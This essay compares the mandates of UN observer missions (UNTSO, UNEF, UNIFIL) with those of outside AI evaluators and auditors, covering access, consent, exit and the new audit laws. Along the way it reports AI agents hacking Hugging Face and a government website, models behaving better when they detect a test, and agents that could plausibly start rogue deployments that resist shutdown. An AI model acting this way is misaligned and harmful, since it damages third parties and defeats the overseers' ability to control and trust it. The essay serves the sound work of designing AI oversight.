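# Mandates for Outside Monitors and AI Auditors in Contested Settings

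## What a mandate contains and what makes a setting contested

A mandate is a document that sets out what an outside body may examine, what it may do, and when its work ends. The United Nations Security Council writes mandates for the officers it sends to monitor a truce. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now negotiate similar documents with the organisations that test those models and check the companies' safety claims.

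Truce observers and AI evaluators can see little without help from the people whose conduct is in question, because those people control the roads, the records or the computers. Whatever the outsiders report will also help someone. If an observer reports that one army moved its guns forward, the other army can take a grievance to the United Nations, while a report that the guns stayed put gives the first army a defence. No mandate that allows reporting can prevent this. But before either side knows whom the findings will favour, drafters can settle what the outsider will examine, with what access, and for how long.

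### Six parts, and a truce in 1948

An observer mission is a group of people, mostly military officers on loan from their governments, who monitor whether two or more armed sides keep an agreement, usually a cease-fire. Dorn (2011), in *Keeping watch*, counts it as the oldest type of UN peace operation. The unarmed observers patrol on foot and in vehicles, staff observation posts and checkpoints, and report what they see. They also try to calm local flare-ups through advice and mediation. Dorn puts a typical mission at 500 to 700 military personnel, compared with 5,000 for the armed force the UN placed between the armies in Sinai in 1956. The Security Council normally authorizes a UN mission, and the host state has almost always had to invite it in.

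The United Nations Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), the first official UN peacekeeping operation, was a mission of this kind. It began with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 50* of 29 May 1948, twelve short paragraphs on the fighting in Palestine. The resolution did not mention UNTSO or specify whether the observers would carry arms, but it included all six parts of a mandate in rough form: object, functions, access, reporting, duration and ending.

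A mandate's object is what the body examines. The Council mostly chose conduct that an officer at a harbour or a crossroads could hope to check: acts of armed force, the arrival of fighting personnel in Palestine or seven named Arab states, the training of men of military age who came in during the cease-fire, and shipments of war material. It excluded the underlying dispute, since hostilities were to cease "without prejudice to the rights, claims and position of either Arabs or Jews". An observer could therefore report a smuggled rifle without taking a view on who should govern Jerusalem.

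Functions are the tasks the body may perform on that object. The Council used the word "supervise". It gave the job to the UN Mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, and a Truce Commission, and promised them enough military observers. It had formed the commission in April, under *Resolution 48* (1948), from the consuls of Belgium, France and the United States in Jerusalem. The observers could watch, talk and write, but the Council gave them no power to stop a convoy. Dorn remarks that "supervision" was an ambitious term for such missions, because conditions rarely placed them above the parties.

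The Council was vaguest about access, meaning the places, people and records the body may reach. It called on all concerned to give the Mediator "the greatest possible assistance" but listed no port, base or depot that he could insist on entering, so each side could decide how much assistance was possible. Access to the Negeb, the southern desert, was still unsettled five months later. A text printed with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 59* of October 1948 lists the permanent stationing of UN observers there among the matters for the two sides to negotiate after a cease-fire.

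The reporting terms were simpler. The Mediator had to report to the Security Council every week, and the Council gave neither side the right to read or amend the reports first.

The mandate was for four weeks. The Council left the starting date to the Mediator, in consultation with the two parties and the Truce Commission. On 7 July, when the four weeks were nearly over, it appealed to both parties to accept an extension. The observer mission, UNTSO, was still operating when Dorn wrote, 63 years after the resolution.

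The last part of a mandate, ending, covers who can stop the work and what happens then. The governments and authorities had until six in the evening, New York time, on 1 June to accept. If either side refused, or accepted and later broke the terms, the Council, which had written the mandate, would take the matter up again and consider action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force. But this clause concerned the truce. The Council did not say who could send the observers home or on what notice, an omission that matters most when relations have already soured.

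### Evaluators and auditors of AI systems

An AI evaluator tests models or examines how a developer handles their risks. Evaluators usually give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what the system can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a company's network or build a biological weapon. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. Some evaluations examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. Developers may respond to the results by making fixes, running more tests, or delaying the release.

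An auditor checks a developer's claim against a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see. Testing a model can fall well short of this. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It explained that its exercises with those models were informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement and provided no meaningful oversight.

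By May 2026 METR was doing something much closer to an audit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had argued in a risk report that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. This resembles an auditor's finding because METR only had to show that the argument for very low risk was inadequate, not that the risk was high. But there is no shared standard for such audits. Evaluators told NPR that no common rules govern how they work with developers or what their reports must include. Several organisations have adopted a voluntary code called AEF-1, but it covers the evaluator's own working conditions and conflicts of interest,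 so a developer could comply fully while running an unsafe laboratory.

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide according to an estimate quoted by NPR. METR is the best known. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies model behaviour and plans to begin examining in December 2026 how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture has entered the field through its AI unit, Faculty. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute helped Apollo evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the Greek outlet LiFO reported in *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* ("I think you are testing me") in October 2025.

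Until the autumn of 2026 most of these bodies worked from outside, often with ten to fourteen days' notice before a release. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. This was the first of three steps towards slower development, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. He thought neither of the later steps would mean much unless someone could check who was keeping to the pace. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. His precedent was banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, but those supervisors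 answer to the state, whereas embedded evaluators enter by agreement with the company.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that he agreed on pacing and that OpenAI would adopt evaluators with the same level of access. This fell short of endorsing the whole plan, as Outlook India noted in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Both companies then began to bring in outside evaluators, a step that a voluntary White House accord also encouraged. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, as AFP reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and in October it began to give METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. There is already dispute over whether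 the OpenAI programme matches what Altman said, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce published the pilot's object, terms of access, reporting rules and six-week length, but no rule for ending it early, a gap the Security Council also left in 1948. Also in November, Amodei (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

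### When a setting is contested

A setting is contested when at least two sides dispute the facts or the rules, and each stands to gain or lose from what an observer reports. Dorn reprints a UN poster from about 1960 that illustrates both conditions with a question about frontier incidents: "Which nation is responsible, whose story is true?"

In a contested setting, some people will resist an accurate report because it is accurate. Secrecy and technical difficulty are separate problems, though a contested setting may have both. A confidentiality agreement and a secure room are enough when a company guards the design of a model that nobody is arguing about. Researchers who disagree over how well a laboratory test result predicts behaviour in the real world need a better method.

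A question can also move from one condition to another. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters for *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. Disputes and redactions follow, and the trade secret becomes part of the disagreement. A technical measurement can likewise become a policy question. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development had helped prompt calls for new regulation by mid-November, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

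There are more sides around an AI developer than around a cease-fire line, and they are less stable. Management wants its safety claims to hold up and its products to ship. Staff may see things differently, so an evaluator who hears only from management hears only one side. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned publicly that the field is losing its ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees are the people who show an outside researcher her blind spots.

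Rivals also read the reports. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Amodei argued for slower development two months later, he linked to METR's investigation to describe how the agents had behaved. He was fair-minded in insisting that every developer should act as though the incident had happened to them, but a finding about OpenAI was now supporting its chief competitor's argument.

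Governments have taken different positions. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. Those harmed by the systems also have a stake, including Hugging Face and an Australian government body whose website OpenAI's agents hacked. The public has the most diffuse stake and no part in negotiating access, though the developers say they are doing all this for the public.

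One organisation can occupy two of these positions. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work, so a company that one developer's agents attacked may examine that developer's rival. This doesn't imply anything improper, but whoever drafts a mandate has to check at the time of drafting who gains from a given finding, rather than rely on job titles.

### How far the comparison carries

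Truce observers and AI evaluators are most alike in depending on access. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but it received four and reduced the scope of its work, as NPR reported. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators first had two days on OpenAI's premises and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The phrase "the greatest possible assistance" fits these arrangements about as well as it fit those of 1948.

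Both settings involve disputed facts and pressure from those under examination. California and OpenAI would each like an outsider's support on whether 80 incidents add up to a loss of control, much as two armies would after a night of shooting. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That may be too strong for a developer that has publicly promised to have evaluators and would be embarrassed to lose them, but it fits SecureBio's four days.

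The comparison with peacekeeping also fails in other ways that a drafter who borrows from it should know about. An evaluator who displeases a developer risks not being invited back, whereas an unarmed observer between two armies can be killed. In the law of armed conflict, a "party" is a belligerent, a status with legal consequences that no evaluator incurs by going easy on a company or treating one unfairly.

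An AI evaluator also usually has one host, the developer, which holds the models, the logs and the staff. By contrast, the Council in 1948 addressed the Arab states and the Jewish and Arab authorities in Palestine. Observers with posts on both sides of a line can compare the two sides' accounts, and if one side bars them, the refusal is conspicuous because the other side lets them in. METR works with several developers and can compare them, but no other developer can show it OpenAI's training runs.

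Armies and AI companies both have secrets, but a problem particular to AI is that the same outsider may work for competing companies and know things about each that the other would pay to learn. Anthropic also gives the risk that some information could help malicious actors as a reason to withhold it.

The widest gap is that a language model, unlike a field gun, may behave differently because someone is watching it. LiFO reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognizing that the conversation was artificial in about 13% of automated test scenarios. Models that do so tend to follow their rules more strictly, which makes the test results look better than they should. That figure comes from a 2025 model, and Selsam's warning suggests the problem has grown since. However, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems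 are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal.

An evaluator's tools can also mislead. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. If a mandate only lets an evaluator question a model, the findings depend on answers from a model that may detect that it is being questioned. The evaluator also needs records of what the model did when nothing suggested a test, and enough time for people to read a good share of them.

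## Consent: who grants a mandate and who can end it

An outside body can get its mandate from the consent of those it examines, from a higher authority, or from a statute. If it works by consent, the two sides negotiate the scope, and the party being examined can end the work by withdrawing consent after any notice it promised. If a higher authority sends it, as the Security Council can under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, that authority sets the scope and can end the work by voting to stop it or by letting the mandate expire. Under a statute, legislators set the scope and courts interpret it. The company or government being examined can't end the work by withdrawing consent, though it can lobby for repeal or move beyond the law's reach.

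Most mandates rest on more than one source of authority. A UN mission normally needs both the Security Council's authority and the host's invitation, so either can end it. A statute may require an audit, but the auditor may still depend on a contract with the company that chooses and pays it. A drafter therefore has to ask separately who gave the outsiders access, who decides what they examine, and who can end their work.

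### Egypt and the UN Emergency Force

The best-known case of a host ending a mission is the UN Emergency Force (UNEF), an armed force that stood between Egypt and Israel from 1956 to 1967. In October 1956 Israel, Britain and France occupied large parts of Egypt. Britain and France could veto action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly set up the force instead. The Assembly cannot station troops in a country that does not want them, so Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld needed Egypt's agreement.

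He settled the terms with President Gamal Abdel Nasser in Cairo that November. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1967) reprints the central exchange. Egypt declared that, when exercising its sovereign rights over the force's presence, it would be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the Assembly's resolution of 5 November. The UN declared itself willing to maintain the force until its task was completed. The two sides did not agree on a notice period or on who would judge when the task was complete.

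Hammarskjöld addressed this gap in a private memorandum of 5 August 1957, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF): Memo on UNEF in Sinai* (1957). He accepted that Egypt had the right to end its consent, since the resolution had not limited its sovereignty. The only question for him was whether that right "should and could in some way be limited", and his solution was to tie it to the completion of the force's task. If Egypt asked the force to leave, the matter would go to the Assembly at once. If the Assembly found the task unfinished and Egypt enforced the withdrawal anyway, Egypt would be breaking its agreement with the UN.

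Hammarskjöld took a milder position in public. In October 1958 he published a summary study of UNEF's experience as a guide for later forces. He held that the UN could not station troops on a state's territory without its consent, and recommended that the UN and the host make paired declarations of good faith like those of 1956. If either thought the other had broken its declaration, the two should exchange views, which he said would not infringe the host's sovereign right.

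On the night of 16 May 1967, an Egyptian brigadier handed UNEF's commander, General Rikhye, a letter from Egypt's chief of staff. Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, ready to act if Israel attacked an Arab country, and the chief of staff wanted Rikhye to withdraw his men from their border posts for their own safety. Rikhye replied that he took orders only from the Secretary-General, by then U Thant.

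Thant saw Egypt's ambassador the same evening and told him that the request had gone through the wrong channel and was unclear. If Egypt wanted UNEF to leave the line temporarily, he would treat that as a request for complete withdrawal, because the UN could not stand aside so that two armies could fight. Egypt was entitled to end its consent, he said, but its government had to tell him directly. The next day he sent Egypt a reminder of its good-faith declaration.

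Egyptian soldiers began taking UNEF's posts before Egypt formally asked the force to leave. On 17 May they occupied the post at El Sabha, leaving two of UNEF's Yugoslav camps behind Egyptian lines. On 18 May they forced sentries out near El Kuntilla and demanded the camp at Sharm el Sheikh, by the Strait of Tiran, giving the Yugoslavs there fifteen minutes to reply. Two artillery shells burst between two other camps. At noon in New York that day, Egypt's foreign minister formally asked for UNEF's withdrawal "as soon as possible". Thant agreed early that evening, less than three weeks before war broke out on 5 June. He added that he had "serious misgivings" and that the withdrawal might have grave implications for peace.

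### Could the UN have refused?

The case against Thant rests on the 1956 exchange. Egypt had promised good faith, the UN had said it would stay until the task was done, and few people thought in May 1967 that the border no longer needed watching. Thant should have gone to the Assembly before he complied, according to the procedure in Hammarskjöld's memorandum, which became public only in June 1967.

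Israel also wanted time, and its ambassador urged Thant not to condone any change "pending the fullest and broadest international consultation", according to JTA's *Thant Reports on His Withdrawal of U.N. Forces* (1967). Golda Meir, then Israel's foreign minister, had already raised the danger in 1957, when she spoke publicly about what would happen to shipping in the Strait of Tiran if Egypt demanded that UNEF leave Sharm el Sheikh.

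Thant's defenders have a good argument from the text. Egypt's declaration referred to a resolution of 5 November 1956 on stopping that autumn's fighting. The Assembly did not call for UNEF to take up positions on the armistice line until 2 February 1957, so it is hard to read the declaration as a promise to host a buffer for as long as the UN thought one necessary. Critics can reply that Egypt's foreign minister repeated the declaration on 8 February, six days after the Assembly gave the force its new job. But he still cited the November resolution, and Egypt had never agreed to the procedure in Hammarskjöld's private memorandum.

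The member states on UNEF's Advisory Committee were the governments best placed to force a debate, but they did not try to either. Thant met them before he sent his reply. He later reported to the Security Council that the committee had the right to ask for the Assembly to be convened and did not use it (United Nations, *UNEF I withdrawal*).

Thant's practical argument is harder to answer than his legal one. In a United Nations report of 19 May, he told the Council that peacekeepers depend on the host's co-operation and goodwill as well as its formal consent. Once Egypt moved its army up to the line, which he said it had "a perfect right" to do, UNEF could no longer act as a buffer, and this happened before the formal request reached him. He was also responsible for the safety of soldiers whom their governments had lent for peacekeeping and could recall. Israel, which wanted UNEF to stay,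 had never let it deploy on the Israeli side of the line, and refused again when he raised the idea on 18 May.

Thant probably could not have kept UNEF working against the will of the Egyptian army around it, but it is less clear that he had to agree within hours to withdraw it. He could have acknowledged the request, asked for an Assembly meeting and let Egypt explain its request there. That might have changed nothing, and every extra day would have put the soldiers at some risk, but it would have given other governments a chance to intervene before the force had to leave. He had also narrowed the options on 16 May, when he ruled out a partial withdrawal before Egypt had clearly said what it wanted.

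Drafters can learn from this case without deciding who was right. Under Hammarskjöld's published terms, the only obstacle to withdrawal once Egypt requested it was an appeal to good faith. A fixed notice period and a compulsory hearing would have delayed the withdrawal without denying Egypt's right to end its consent.

### UNIFIL: an ending from above

The UN Security Council is ending the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), although Lebanon had asked to keep it. UNIFIL has patrolled the country's southern border with Israel since 1978, under mandates that the Council renews for limited periods. On 28 August 2025 the Council voted unanimously, in Resolution 2790, to extend the mandate "for a final time" (United Nations, 2025). UNIFIL must stop operating on 31 December 2026 and withdraw within a year of that date.

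France drafted the resolution, which passed after a compromise with the United States, according to The Fiji Times' *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission 'for a final time'*. The United Nations' *Security Council: UN peacekeeping mission in Lebanon extended for a 'final time'* (2025) reports that the American representative told the Council it was time for Lebanese forces to take on more responsibility without UN peacekeepers, while her French colleague warned that a premature withdrawal could undermine the Lebanese government's efforts in the south.

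The United States had leverage over UNIFIL because the mission's mandate had an expiry date. When a mandate lapses unless the Council renews it, any permanent member can end the mission by vetoing the renewal. France could bargain over UNIFIL's timetable but could not make the United States vote for another year. UNTSO, the truce observer mission of 1948, has had no expiry date since its early extensions, so ending it takes a new Council decision, which any permanent member can veto.

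The Council at least planned UNIFIL's departure, which nobody had done for UNEF. It gave the force sixteen months' notice and then a year to leave. During that year UNIFIL keeps only limited powers, such as protecting UN personnel, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution 2790 Renewing UNIFIL Mandate* (2025). The Council also asked the Secretary-General to explore, by 1 June 2026, how the UN could keep implementing Resolution 1701, the 2006 text on which the border arrangements rest, after UNIFIL leaves, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2790* (2025). UNIFIL is now close to its last day of operations under this timetable, but the obligations it was sent to monitor will continue after it leaves.

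### Consent by contract: METR's pilot

A developer can leave an evaluation far more quietly than Egypt ended its agreement with the UN. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how its staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

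METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report on the industry. The companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. In the public report, METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down.

No law required any of this, so METR's mandate came entirely from its agreements with the companies. Those agreements gave no company the right to approve the industry report. METR sent out a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to comments. It previously had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval, and it calls the new terms a meaningful improvement.

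The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this explicitly only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of that information. METR prepared the private reports before the companies gave this approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings and then left.

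Silent exit can make problems look rarer in the published report than they were among all the entrants. Suppose 20 companies join an exercise on these terms and the evaluator finds a serious problem at 10 of them. Every company with a clean private report stays, while half of those with a bad one leave. That leaves 15 companies, 5 of which have a problem. A reader who assumes the published results represent all the entrants will put the rate at one in three, when it is one in two. More generally, if a share *p* of entrants have a problem, a fraction *e* of those leave, and no others leave, the share with a problem among the companies that stay is *p*(1 − *e*)/(1 − *pe*).

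The reader also learns very little about the companies that left. An announced departure would prove that a company has a problem, because in this example only companies with problems leave. If it leaves silently, the reader can't distinguish it from companies that never took part. Suppose there are 20 of those, and half have problems. Then 15 of the 25 absent companies have a problem, and a company's absence raises the reader's estimate that it has one only from 50% to 60%. Real companies also leave for innocent reasons, such as a lawyer's worries about trade secrets, so even an announced departure would be weaker evidence in practice.

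There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but the four names in the report do not establish that only four joined. If the companies with the weakest safeguards had dropped out, the industry would be in a worse state than METR described, and its warning about small rogue deployments would be stronger. But METR's conclusion that agents could not make such deployments highly robust can safely be applied only to the companies that stayed.

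If a company can leave without damaging its reputation, the possibility that it will leave gives it leverage in every argument about wording, even if it never makes the threat. METR openly acknowledges this pressure, saying that it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good working relationships with developers. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful researchers drop weak claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about which claims were weak.

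There is a decent case for starting with the silent exit, since nobody had an established template and a company may be readier to open its records if it knows that it can stop. METR says it got more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in its previous evaluations. The obvious improvement is to publish the list of entrants on the first day and leave each of them free to withdraw. The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026, including Anthropic's agreement with METR, are already public, so outsiders might notice if one ended early.

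### Audits required by law

Legislators have begun to replace some of this consent with legal duties, but the new laws differ in what they require. The table compares them with the voluntary White House Accord.

| Instrument | Must a developer submit? | Who chooses the examiner? | Subject of the examination | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the European Commission opens an evaluation | The Commission | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
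| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | Compliance with Section 10 of the Act, and the related internal controls | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| California SB 813 | No | Whoever commissions the audit | The expertise and independence of auditors who seek state designation | Designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Whoever commissions the audit, from a state register | The registration and conduct of auditors | 1 January 2029 |
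| White House Accord | No, but six companies have promised to | The developer | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Signed 29 September 2026, with no deadline |

The European Union relies least on the developer's agreement. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model (one capable of many kinds of task) when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model's programming interface or source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has no say over when an evaluation ends. But the Commission decides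 whether to begin one, so a developer could go years without being evaluated.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the laws of California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own handling of risk. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so at least one company that expects to be audited supported making the audits compulsory.

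The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the statute refers to "the requirements of this Section". Section 10 covers the developer's published safety framework, its transparency reports and the truth of its statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15. An auditor must therefore check that the company has set out how it will identify and respond to incidents, but need not check whether it reported a particular incident on time.

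The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. In the report, the auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

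The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. METR's pilot did not require this for every redaction. The state's Attorney General, the only official who can enforce the Act, also receives the redacted copy. Failing to have the audit done is a violation, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

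A developer can also lawfully leave the Illinois regime under Section 17, which lets it comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The federal rules would have to require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so a promise to hire an auditor would not be enough.

California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to use them. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in the state. A state agency must write rules for designating auditors with demonstrated expertise, and for suspending or removing them. Designated auditors will report each year on their methods, funding and governance. Developers have an incentive to be audited because, if someone sues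 over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through this process is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

AB 1405 has more force, but its requirements apply to the auditors. From 2029, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

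### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is a voluntary agreement, not a law. The president described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

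The companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider is to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This adequately defines what the outsider examines and for what purpose, but the companies did not say what the outsider may see, how long the work lasts or who can end it. They named the board committee, rather than the public, as the recipient of the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also did not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method.

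A company could therefore keep this promise by having an auditor read a few documents, report to three directors and leave after a week, or by giving an embedded team access for years. The signatories agreed to meet to establish standards and acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the steps into law. Until then, each company writes its own mandate. The accord still has some use, because a chief executive who signed it in front of the president will find it awkward to have no outside auditor at all.

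### What a right of entry does not secure

A statute solves only part of the problem METR described, which is that an evaluator depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. A developer covered by the Illinois Act cannot leave the process unnoticed, because a missing audit report is visible and failing to have the audit is an offence. Readers will know which companies should have published, so the selection effect in METR's pilot largely disappears.

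But the developer still chooses the auditor. It must hire one every year, and Section 10 does not require it to hire the same one twice. A firm that finds material deviations in 2028 may lose the contract for 2029, even though its fee did not depend on its findings. The Commission's evaluators do not face this risk, because the company neither hires nor dismisses them.

It is harder to compel people to be candid with monitors than to compel them to let monitors in. Security Council orders bound Iraq to admit UNSCOM, the UN's weapons inspectors in the 1990s, but Iraq still concealed weapons programmes from them. The Illinois Act makes it unlawful to issue a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees who disclose violations. These provisions discourage lies, but they do not oblige an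 engineer to mention a log file that the auditor has not requested, and an auditor new to the company may not know that the file exists.

Auditors need expertise to know what to request, and the field is so small that it may not have enough. Many evaluators have learned the work through voluntary access. The Illinois legislators asked for demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models. An established accounting firm could meet that standard by hiring a few specialists. It would know a great deal about internal controls but might know little about whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

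The auditor also needs a standard. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with accounting rules that the company did not write. In Illinois, the developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the required topics and whether the developer follows it. A developer with lax thresholds and good records could therefore pass, while one that sometimes missed stricter thresholds would have to explain its deviations in public.

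Business groups have cited the lack of standards as a reason not to regulate auditors at all. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature", according to a Citizen Portal summary of the hearing. She warned that a registry without clear standards would promote audits of inconsistent quality. She is right that standards are missing, but waiting is unlikely to produce them, since auditing standards tend to develop out of audits. An earlier version of California's SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a state Assembly committee analysis, but legislators dropped this before the bill passed. The enacted law leaves the state agency to identify standards with the help of working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

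A right of entry may give an auditor less access than a good agreement would. METR's pilot gave it unreleased models and their raw chains of thought. The Illinois Act guarantees access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing a model. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, and might win. If the developer disagrees, the auditor can ask the Attorney General to intervene or accept whatever further access the developer offers.

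## Neutrality, impartiality and independence

An auditor can see every record it asks for and still write a flattering report, because it wants next year's contract or shares the company's view of what counts as dangerous. Neutrality, impartiality and independence are different qualities, though critics of such an auditor often treat them as the same. A drafter who secures one may get neither of the others.

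A neutral body takes no side and gives no side an advantage. An impartial body applies the same standard to every side, even when the result favours one of them. An independent body is free from control by those it examines, whether through its money, staff, access or right to publish.

Suppose two armies agree to keep heavy guns at least five kilometres from a cease-fire line. The northern army then breaks the rule with nine guns and the southern army with one.

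If the northern army has nine guns and the southern army has one, monitors who are only neutral report one gun on each side so that neither army gains a talking point. They would do the same if the numbers were reversed, but their report omits eight northern guns. They also lack independence because both armies pay them and can dismiss them.

Monitors can be impartial without being neutral or independent. For example, monitors might find nine guns belonging to the north and one belonging to the south, count all ten by the same measure, and publish the result. That is impartial, but if they then tow the guns away, they are not neutral, because the north loses nine guns and the south loses one, which shifts the military balance. Nor are they independent if they are officers on loan from the two armies, which can recall them at any time.

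Monitors can be independent without being neutral or impartial. For example, monitors of a conflict between north and south might have their own endowment, a right of entry and freedom to publish, but still want the south to win. They might then report the north's guns and ignore the south's.

Independence matters mainly because it protects impartiality. Readers can rarely check whether an evaluator weighed secret evidence fairly, but they can often find out who pays it, which is why debates about AI evaluators so often turn to funding.

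### How the UN redefined impartiality

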